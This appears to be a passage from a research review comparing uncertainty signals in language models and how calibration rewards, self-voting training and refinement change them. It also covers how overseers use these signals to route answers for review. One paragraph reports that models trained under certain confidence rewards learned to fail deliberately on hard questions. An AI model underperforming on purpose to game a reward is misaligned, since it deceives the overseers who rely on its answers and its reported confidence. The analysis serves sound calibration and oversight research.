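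Podolak and Verma suspected that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty and can only summarize the alternatives that come up in its trace. To test this, they gave the model's traces, each about 3,400 tokens long, to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and predicted which one the model would give. The entropy of that prediction had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the model's own stated confidence.

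A separate model could therefore detect errors from the trace about as well as the model that wrote it. But the two measures may not be based on the same evidence, since measures with the same AUROC can still detect different errors. The rank correlation between them was 0.57, so one ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Some of the mismatch may be an artifact, because models tend to give round numbers, which creates ties that limit the correlation.

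The reader may also have had unintended help. Its instructions called for the list of candidates to include the correct answer even if the trace never mentioned it. When the model had overlooked the right answer, including it in the list could have raised the reader's entropy specifically on questions the model got wrong.

When the model answered without reasoning, the variation among its sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.88, so its answer probabilities already contained information about its uncertainty. Its stated confidence did not reflect that information and had a near-random AUROC of 0.56. The researchers also take the 0.56 as a sign that the model has no hidden sense of its uncertainty, but their sampling results suggest it does. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration worsened when they removed alternatives from a reasoning trace. This is better evidence that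 the trace influences stated confidence, though neither experiment shows that the trace is the only source of that confidence.

### When every run reasons at length

Del and colleagues measured both signals on complete reasoning traces from three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3-30B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) on 17 tasks. Each model answered every question ten times, with up to 60,000 tokens per run. The researchers then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of the ten runs at random and calculated the AUROC each time. The table gives averages over the models and tasks, multiplied by 100.

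| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
| Vote share | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Average of the two signals | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Vote share | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Average of the two signals | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

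In all three fields, the confidence stated in a single run had a higher AUROC than the vote share of two runs, though the difference in mathematics is within the margin of error. With two runs, averaging the two signals was far better than using either alone. Their average over two runs even beat each signal alone over eight.

A vote share from two runs is weak mainly because it can take only two values. Either the runs agree or they don't. If they agree for a fraction $a_R$ of the right answers and $a_W$ of the wrong ones, then

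$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_R - a_W}{2}$$

If the runs agree on 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the AUROC is only 0.675, even though disagreement is a strong warning when it occurs. AUROC compares random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and a tie in vote share counts for half a point. Here, 59% of pairs are tied, usually because the runs fully agreed on both answers.

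Stated confidence can break those ties. If it favors the right answer in 75% of the tied pairs, the AUROC rises to

$$0.95 \times 0.40 + 0.59 \times 0.75 \approx 0.82$$

This is about the size of the improvement Del and colleagues found in mathematics. It also helps explain why the weighting of the two signals hardly mattered in their tests. With equal weights and two runs, an answer on which the runs disagree can outrank one on which they agree only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points higher, which must be rare. Most other weights give nearly the same order, with answers sorted first by whether the runs agree and then by stated confidence.

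Combining stated confidence and vote share from two runs beat either signal alone from eight runs on 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions were law, AIME and GPQA Diamond. On law questions, stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 57.4 from one run and 59.4 from eight. Vote share reached 61.4 from two runs and 66.8 from eight, slightly above the combination's 65.4 from two.

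On AIME, the vote share of two runs had an AUROC of 82.6, and the stated confidence of one run had 66.4. These figures are very uncertain because the test has only 60 problems. gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of them right, so its AUROC depends on two or three errors. The prompt may also have lowered the AUROC of stated confidence. In a comparison of prompts, simply asking for a confidence score gave an average AUROC of 73.2 in mathematics, while the prompt used for the main results, which told the model to reflect on its certainty, gave 69.4.

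Del and colleagues say that vote share did not overtake stated confidence with up to eight runs. That is true of the three averages, but at eight runs vote share was ahead in law and AIME, and narrowly ahead in physics and engineering.

Combining the signals helps less as the number of runs grows. The rank correlation between stated confidence and vote share rose with each added run, and going from two runs to eight improved the combination by 4.2 points in mathematics and about 2 in the other fields. A small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) fits this pattern. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement among GPT-4.1 mini's many samples had a correlation of 0.31 with whether the majority answer was right. Averaging the agreement rank with the ranks of other signals gave a correlation of 0.30. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

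### One stated confidence against ten samples

Some newer models state their confidence well enough that sampling nine more answers doesn't help. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, compared one stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on six test sets covering general reasoning, mathematics, programming and exam questions with images. The averages below are calculated from their results.

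| Model | Average AUROC, one stated confidence | Average AUROC, ten samples | Sets on which ten samples did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.705 | 0.775 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.752 | 0.792 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.743 | 0.756 | 3 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.790 | 0.734 | 0 of 6 |

Ten times the computation improved AUROC by 7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but made the signal worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's stated confidence was also well calibrated, with an ECE of at most 0.075 on every set, whereas the ECE of its vote share ranged from 0.09 to 0.26. An overseer would have to test both signals on a given model before choosing one.

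The type of answer matters too. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so on programming problems Zhang and colleagues had to score agreement by how similar the programs' text was. This score ranked answers fairly well but was badly calibrated. On short factual questions like those in SimpleQA, they report that agreement is still the better signal.

They ran these comparisons to test their own method, which looks up how often the model was right on similar past questions when it stated a similar confidence. With one new answer per question, the method matched or beat agreement among ten samples in 23 of the 24 comparisons. It needs a store of graded answers, but where one exists, it may help more than nine extra samples.

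*SELFDOUBT* reports similar results for seven reasoning models on three multiple-choice tests. A single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.745, against 0.741 for semantic entropy over ten samples. Combining the stated confidence with the length of the trace raised the AUROC to 0.775 without another run. Despite its lower AUROC, semantic entropy was better at keeping errors out of the answers that a system releases. As the system withheld more and more of the doubtful answers, the average accuracy of the rest was 0.899 with semantic entropy, against 0.877.

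### Why reasoning strengthens agreement in some studies and weakens it in others

Studies also disagree about whether reasoning makes agreement among samples a better or worse signal. They varied the amount of reasoning in different ways, and they did not all hold the same thing constant.

| Study | Held equal | Change in reasoning | Agreement as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch and colleagues | 10 samples | From direct answers to reasoning first | Better in most comparisons |
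| Ding | 50 samples | From a plain prompt to a chain of thought | Slightly better |
| Althoubi | 8 samples | From no reasoning trace to a long one | Slightly worse |
| Del and colleagues | Tokens | From low to high effort | Clearly worse |

Del and colleagues got their result with gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. They matched the number of tokens, so the short, low-effort runs had more votes, and more votes improve the signal even if reasoning length has no effect. In their main experiment, going from two runs to eight raised the AUROC of vote share in mathematics by about 9 points. If a low-effort run used a quarter as many tokens as a high-effort one, the extra votes alone would give low effort an advantage of roughly that size. The result is a good reason to prefer many short runs when agreement is the only signal available, but it doesn't show that long reasoning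 makes each vote less informative.

Token matching can't explain Althoubi's result, since both modes had eight samples. How the models answered before longer reasoning was added may matter more. Welch and colleagues began with models that answered directly, while Qwen3 seems to have written out its working on mathematics problems even with its reasoning trace turned off, since its answers varied widely in length. A little working may help mainly by making right answers agree, because a correct calculation gives the same answer each time. Much longer reasoning may then do more to make the remaining wrong answers agree, as Althoubi's concentrated errors suggest.

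This explanation also fits the pet photographs in Welch and colleagues' study, where naming a breed requires no calculation and reasoning made agreement worse. It fits less well with the AUROC of 0.86 that Podolak and Verma found for unreasoned answers in mathematics. But their test mixed grade-school problems with AIME problems, which a model can hardly solve without reasoning, so the score may mostly reflect the difference between easy and hard problems. Nobody has yet measured agreement in a single model from no reasoning to very long reasoning with the number of samples fixed.

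Longer reasoning can also raise accuracy but lower the AUROC of agreement, if it mostly corrects errors on which the samples disagreed and leaves errors that every sample repeats.

The answer format affects how well agreement among samples predicts correctness. In the data that Ding analyzed, the correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer was between 0.20 and 0.38 on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and between 0.31 and 0.59 on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Wrong samples often match by chance when there are only three wrong options. But the format can't explain why reasoning helps in one study and hurts in another, because each study compared more and less reasoning on the same questions.

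Differences between models can be as large as the effect of reasoning. On GPQA, a chain of thought raised the correlation for GPT-4.1 mini from 0.26 to 0.38, a change of borderline statistical significance. On AIME, it raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.58. In other GPQA runs without a chain of thought, the correlation was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.20 for the larger GPT-4.1. The larger model gave the same answer more often across samples but was no more accurate. Ding repeated this comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions. Both models were right 48% of the time, but average agreement was 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1 mini.

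### Which approach gives more right answers?

Most users want right answers, so a ranking signal is of little use if the method behind it gets too few questions right. Besides independent sampling and a single long trace, a model can use *sequential refinement*, in which it makes an attempt, reads it and tries again, perhaps several times. Later text builds on earlier text, as in long reasoning, but each round also produces an answer that can be counted in a vote.

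Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, compared sequential refinement with independent sampling on five open models. They used two years of AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, with three, six or nine attempts of at most 4,096 tokens each. Sequential refinement was more accurate in 43 of 45 settings, with one tie and one loss. The largest difference was for Qwen3-235B with six attempts, which got 23 of the 2025 AIME problems right (76.7%) by refinement and 9 (30.0%) by voting among independent samples.

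In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found instead that independent sampling was more accurate than sequential sampling for the same number of attempts. They tested Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek models and Gemini 2.5 on the 2025 AIME and on programming problems. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models could use a context of 32,000 tokens, and Gemini could reason without a set limit.

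The cap of 4,096 tokens probably explains much of the conflict. An independent attempt that reaches the cap may end without an answer, and Sharma and Chopra left such attempts out of the vote. A refining model can continue its unfinished work in the next round, so six rounds amount to one trace of up to 24,576 tokens. If so, refinement should help most on problems that need long solutions. Averaged over all models and numbers of attempts, its advantage was about 18 points on the 2024 AIME and 19 on the 2025 AIME, but only 4.5 on GPQA.

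Results for gpt-oss-20b support the same conclusion. In Del and colleagues' experiments, a single run of up to 60,000 tokens solved about 96% of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. With nine capped attempts, Sharma and Chopra solved 63% of the 2024 problems and 43% of the 2025 problems by voting, and 67% and 57% by refinement. The two studies may have used different effort settings, but the capped runs clearly scored far below what the model can achieve.

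The choice of models probably matters too. Three of the five models in Sharma and Chopra's study were instruct models, which follow instructions but lack the long reasoning mode of the models Gu and colleagues used. Under the cap, refinement's average advantage was about 24 points for the two Qwen instruct models, 8 for the third, Kimi-K2, and 6 for the two gpt-oss reasoning models. Separating the two explanations would require running the same models with and without the cap. Sharma and Chopra varied the total budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and refinement stayed 7 to 9 points ahead, but they did this only with one instruct model on GPQA.

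The two studies also matched different quantities, and each choice favored the method that won in that study. Sharma and Chopra matched the tokens the model could write but not those it had to read. Over six full rounds, a model that rereads all its earlier attempts processes up to 61,440 additional tokens. Gu and colleagues matched the number of attempts, but their refining models reasoned much less in later rounds, so refinement used less computation.

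Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the advantage of independent sampling. The first was that it uses a vote, but refinement remained behind even when they took a vote among its rounds. The second was that refinement has a longer input, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63% when they put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of programming problems. The evidence was stronger for the third, that refinement explores less. When Gemini was given all its earlier solutions, its reasoning fell to fewer than 2,000 tokens on average by the later rounds, and its successive solutions were more alike than independent ones. On one AIME problem with the answer 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in two successive rounds with nearly identical arguments. Refinement caught up in two of three models when the researchers showed them the errors from hidden tests of their programs,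 which a user would not normally have.

This copying also makes agreement a less reliable measure of the model's uncertainty. If a model answers 147 in eight independent runs, each run reached that answer separately, whereas in eight rounds of refinement the last seven may only repeat the first. In that case, a vote share of 1 is very weak evidence that the model is sure.

Sharma and Chopra also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to attempts in which the model was more certain of its words. They averaged the entropy of the token probabilities over each attempt and weighted its vote by the inverse:

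$$w_i = \frac{1}{H_i}$$

Weighting each attempt's vote by the inverse of its token entropy can let a minority answer win. If two attempts with entropies of 0.5 and 0.6 give one answer, and a third with an entropy of 0.25 gives another, the first answer scores 2 + 1.67 = 3.67 and the second scores 4. With six independent attempts, this weighting beat a plain vote in all six settings tested, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. On AIME, each gain was one problem out of 30. Among 30 settings with refinement, it beat the plain vote in 17, tied in 12 and lost in one. Althoubi found no reliable benefit from weighted votes in a much larger set of comparisons, so these small gains are weak evidence that token entropy improves a vote.

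A model can also use both approaches, first sampling answers independently and then reasoning over them. *HeavySkill* (2026) drew 16 independent attempts at each of 10,000 problems and then had a model deliberate over them before answering. This was consistently more accurate than a plain vote. When more than half of the attempts were right, the final answer was right over 98% of the time. When fewer than half were right, a vote often fails, but deliberation could still recover the correct answer. Because the first attempts are independent, an overseer can count their disagreements before the second stage replaces them with one answer. This method requires 16 complete attempts and a further run to read them.

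## How does training change these signs of doubt?

Training strongly affects how much a model's answers vary and how much confidence it states. Huang and colleagues' results suggested that training models to follow instructions makes their samples agree more on wrong answers. Reasoning models usually also go through reinforcement learning, where the standard reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. This improves accuracy but doesn't reward the model for showing doubt. Researchers have since tried to fix this by changing the reward.

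### Why a reward for right answers favors guessing

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under any grading that gives only 1 or 0, with 0 for declining, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper use this kind of grading. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a right answer earns the same with 55% confidence as with 99%.

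Training can make a model's sampled answers agree more often than they are right. Suppose 100 questions look alike to a model, and answer A is right on 60 of them and answer B on the other 40. If the model gives A and B in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. It would be right 60% of the time if it always gave A, so training pushes it toward doing that. A's vote share then rises from about 0.6, which matched its chance of being right, to 1, even though A is still right on only 60 of the questions.

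### The loss of entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured this concentration in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The entropy of the model's token probabilities soon collapsed. Before training, right responses generally had higher token probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap between them.

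The researchers then added a term to the training objective that either discouraged or encouraged entropy. Overconfidence got worse when the term discouraged entropy and eased when it encouraged it. Entropy and overconfidence are partly linked by definition, because low entropy means high probabilities for the chosen tokens. The narrower gap is more informative, because it means the probabilities separate right from wrong responses less well. But this evidence comes from one model, and it covers the wording of whole responses as well as their answers.

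Training can raise accuracy without lowering entropy. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary training run.

Training a model to imitate correct answers can also concentrate its samples on fewer answers. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, trained Llama-3-8B to reproduce correct answers to mathematics problems without any reasoning. Between the first and fourth pass through the data, its accuracy with one sample rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the chance that at least one of 256 samples was right fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model was putting more probability on its most likely answer, which was usually wrong.

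### Errors removed and alternatives lost

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the stages of training. They used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released versions from each stage. They generated 16 outputs per prompt from each version on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

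| Version | Imitating examples | Learning from preferred responses | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate reasoning traces from just two other models. Reinforcement learning alone, used for the RL-Zero models, removed little variety, which seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' result. However, Jin and colleagues measured how probability was spread across possible next tokens, while Karouzos and colleagues compared the meanings of finished outputs. The RL-Zero models also stayed much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K compared with 93% for Think.

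Some of the variety lost in training consisted of errors. If 16 answers include eight different errors and training corrects all eight, the answers become less varied because they are better. To separate this from harmful narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among only the correct outputs. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the overall drop also appeared among the correct outputs. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another.

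The variety of a model's solutions affects how much it gains from voting. On a set of algebra problems, two models each had an accuracy of about 49%. Majority voting over 16 samples added 15 points for the model with more varied correct solutions and 7 points for the other, whose correct solutions were half as varied. Models with equal accuracy can differ in this way because voting corrects scattered errors but not errors a model repeats in every sample.

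The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the model that gained less was a version of Think with its reasoning suppressed, a condition it was not trained for. Second, varied correct solutions can't directly help a vote, because they all count as votes for the same answer. They probably come with more varied errors, which do help.

Narrowing among the wrong answers matters most to an overseer, but the study's breakdown does not measure it. The danger does appear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, where majority voting made every model less accurate.

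Suppressing the Think models' reasoning did not restore the overall variety of their outputs, so the narrowing was already in their weights. In mathematics, though, their outputs contradicted one another more often without reasoning, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to more varied wrong answers. That agrees with Althoubi's finding that turning reasoning on makes a model's errors more alike.

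### When agreement itself earns the reward

Some methods train a model on its own votes. *Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) samples a group of answers to a question without an answer key and rewards those that match the majority. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyze how this training changes the model's answers.

In their simplest model, the reward for answer $i$ is $p_i$, the chance that another sample agrees with it. Training then changes the answer's logit $z_i$ at the rate

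$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$$

and the ratio between any two answers changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i - p_j.$$

The more common answer's lead therefore grows, and it grows faster as it gets wider. Suppose 45% of samples give one wrong answer, 40% give the right answer and 15% give another wrong one. The two leading answers both have shares above the sum of squares, 0.385, so both gain at first, the wrong one faster. Once the third answer has nearly gone, the right one starts to shrink as well. In the end every sample gives the wrong answer, and its vote share has risen from 0.45, which was a clear warning, to 1.

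A natural remedy is to pull the probabilities back toward equality while training. Hwang and Hwang prove that with $n$ possible answers and a pull of strength $c$, there are three cases:

- If $c < 1/n$, training almost always commits to whichever answer was most common at the start.
- If $c > n/(4(n-1))$, all answers become equally likely.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

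For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. In the first two cases, vote share becomes useless as a check because it ends up either high for every question or low for every question. A term that treats all answers alike cannot change their order, so a wrong majority stays ahead unless outside evidence counts against it.

The proofs consider one question at a time, with a fixed list of answers whose logits can move freely, but in a real model all questions share the same parameters. The proofs also assume that training follows the exact average gradient in tiny steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from small groups of samples. When the researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice questions, the leading letter changed on some questions after they had collapsed, which the theory does not allow.

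The main prediction held up in a more realistic test. Hwang and Hwang ran TTRL on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps, between 66% and 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed, meaning that at least 95% of the answers were identical. Accuracy with one sample rose from 35% to 48%, mostly catching up with the accuracy of the majority answer, which was no higher than before.

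A bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse. If seven of eight samples agree, the eighth gets a bonus of $\ln 8$ and the others get $\ln(8/7)$, a difference of $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. Matching the majority earns a reward of 1, so the rare answer should earn more in total if the bonus has a weight above 1/1.95, or about 0.51. With a weight of 0.6, at most 2% of the tracked problems had collapsed by the end. At least one of 32 samples was right on 71% of problems, compared with 56% under plain TTRL, but accuracy with one sample was only 37%.

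The researchers also had a separate model pick the best of 32 samples. Its pick was correct on 53% of problems after plain TTRL, 57% after TTRL with the bonus, and 60% when the samples came from the untrained model.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward so that confidence counts. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and pays

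$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the squared error used in the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last form shows that the best confidence to state is $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36, while stating 95% earns about 0.24. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09.

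The reward must include a term for being right. Without it, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and honest confidence has an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, the maximum. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. If the squared error has a weight $k$, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $p - kp(1-p)$. With $k = 2$ this is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so a model would do better to fail on purpose at every question it finds hard. Any weight up to 1 is safe. The logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, is also unsafe: with $p = 0.3$ and honest confidence, the expected reward is −0.31. In experiments on real question sets, they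 found that models did learn to fail selectively under unsafe rewards.

RLCR does not teach a model to decline. "I don't know" counts as wrong, so it earns 0 when given with 0% confidence. An attempt with an honest confidence of $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, which is never less than 0.

### A penalty for wrong answers

To make declining worthwhile, Kalai and colleagues propose a different grading rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold stated in the question. Answering is better than declining if

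$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, with 0.75 it costs 3, and with 0.9 it costs 9. Ordinary grading is the case $t = 0$, where any guess is worth making. Because the question states the threshold, a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors are costly.

The rule and RLCR are closely related. Imagine that the model takes the same question under every threshold at once, and that stating a confidence $c$ means answering wherever $t$ is below $c$ and declining elsewhere. If each threshold has the weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

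$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-c)^2$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2.$$

These are exactly the rewards RLCR uses. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that other weights produce other safe rewards, including some that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how ordinary grading discourages even a simple use of parallel sampling. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if they judged their two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so the check would hurt them in a ranking by accuracy. Suppose the check turns ten wrong answers and four right ones into refusals. Under the proposed rule, it raises the score if $10t/(1-t)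 > 4$, which holds for any threshold $t$ above 0.29.

Such a rule changes what pays, but a model that is sure of a popular misconception will still answer and be wrong.

### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA that come with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the text often lacked the information needed to be sure of the answer. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering facts, science, mathematics and common sense.

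| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness alone, the model's ECE equaled its error rate on HotpotQA and its AUROC was 0.50, as would happen if it claimed 100% confidence every time. Training lowered ECE on HotpotQA only because the model made fewer errors. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose.

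The correctness-only model still showed some doubt in its answer probabilities. On HotpotQA, these ranked its answers with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the confidence RLCR taught. So on familiar questions, RLCR mainly taught the model to express its doubt in words and on the right scale. On the other datasets, RLCR also improved the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60 for answer probability.

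RLCR's prompt also told the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Adding this analysis to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and more than halved the number of tokens the model wrote. The reward therefore affected calibration far more than the analysis did.

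Parallel sampling remained useful after this training. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain vote, on average over the seven sets. The weights that brought Althoubi no reliable gain came from signals that had not been trained to be calibrated. Sampling also showed that, on new tasks, the model was still too sure of answers that contradicted one another. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidences in the different answers should add up to at most 1, but they often added up to more.

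### Why stated confidence stays bunched at the top

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a limit to RLCR in Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length. Before calibration training, its stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, they prove, training pushes the model toward a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already outputs it. A model that almost never outputs "30%" will be slow to learn when 30% is right. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

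Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to imitate examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4, the true success rate. The researchers choose equal numbers of examples for each target, and the model learns confidence from all of them but reasoning only from the right ones. Sampling many answers during training thus improves a confidence estimate that the model can later give in a single run.

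With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight sets of mathematics problems and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of other questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on the mathematics problems and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the other questions, and accuracy did not fall. Imitation alone was not enough, since it lowered AUROC on the other questions relative to the original model.

Two other methods also go beyond a reward for the final number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that, on programming problems, right and wrong answers shared the same few confidence values even after calibration training. Its method reads confidence directly from the model's output probabilities, so training can adjust it without the model first having to write a particular number. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

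### Does the calibration carry over?

Calibration learned on one kind of task carries over only partly to others. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR's ECE was seven times as high on the six new datasets as on HotpotQA. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR's ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other tasks. In both cases, RLCR still had a lower ECE on new tasks than correctness-only training, which gave 0.46 and 0.49.

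After training, a model's ability to rank its answers by confidence sometimes holds up better than the accuracy of the confidence values themselves. After training on HotpotQA, AUROC, which measures the ranking, was almost the same on new tasks, at 0.68 against 0.69. After training on mathematics, it fell from 0.67 to 0.60, and for the model prepared with CalibSFT it fell from 0.86 to 0.71. A model that learns to judge its doubt from missing paragraphs may be using cues that apply widely, while signs of trouble in a calculation may be little help in judging whether it remembers a fact.

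There is much less evidence about longer reasoning. The RLCR responses in Damani and colleagues' main experiments averaged only 250 to 300 tokens, including the analysis of uncertainty. Wang, Luo and colleagues varied the token budget on the 2026 AIME, and CalibSFT kept its advantage at every budget. At 10,000 tokens, it cut ECE from 0.227 to 0.110. Because this compares two trained models at each budget, it doesn't show that either model's confidence stays accurate as its reasoning gets longer. An error of 0.11 is also still large for a model trained on mathematics.

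## Which signals can an overseer use in practice?

An overseer, whether a person or a program, has to accept each answer, send it for review or reject it. A signal is useful if it helps the overseer avoid accepting wrong answers without sending too many correct ones for review.

### Risk and coverage

*Coverage* is the share of answers the overseer accepts without review, and *risk* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The overseer samples each question several times and reviews every answer on which the samples disagree. If the samples disagree on 50 right answers and 120 wrong ones, the overseer reviews 170 answers and catches 60% of the errors. The overseer accepts the other 830, so coverage is 83% and risk is 80/830, or 9.6%. Reviewing 170 answers at random would have caught only about 34 errors.

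Suppose the model repeats more of its errors, so that only 60 wrong answers show disagreement. The reviewer then has 110 answers to read, and coverage rises to 89%. But 140 of the 890 accepted answers are wrong, a risk of 15.7%. An overseer who sees only the disagreements could easily mistake this for an improvement, because a better model would also produce fewer of them. To check whether the model has improved, someone has to grade a sample of the accepted answers. It would take a few hundred to reliably tell a risk of 9.6% from one of 15.7%.

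Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in their original wording and in altered versions. The models got 8.7% of the original questions wrong. Accepting only the answers that stayed consistent across versions would keep 89.7% of the original answers (coverage), and 5.8% of those would be wrong (risk). Reviewing the remaining tenth would catch 40% of the errors.

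Moving the threshold changes coverage and risk, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. The area under the curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. On 50 GPQA questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini, Ding found an area of 0.44 for agreement, 0.41 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and 0.30 for stated confidence. But the program could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions, and those may have been easier than the rest. On 50 AIME problems, it could extract only three stated confidences. An overseer therefore needs a rule for answers without a readable confidence.

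### What each signal costs

| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text of the answer | A few tokens | Almost none |
| Vote share | Text of the answers | A full run per extra sample | Small if runs are simultaneous |
| Semantic entropy | Text of the answers | Extra runs, plus a model to group them | Somewhat more |
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | None | None |
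| Trace entropy | Token probabilities for the whole trace | None | None |
| Trace length | A token count | None | None |

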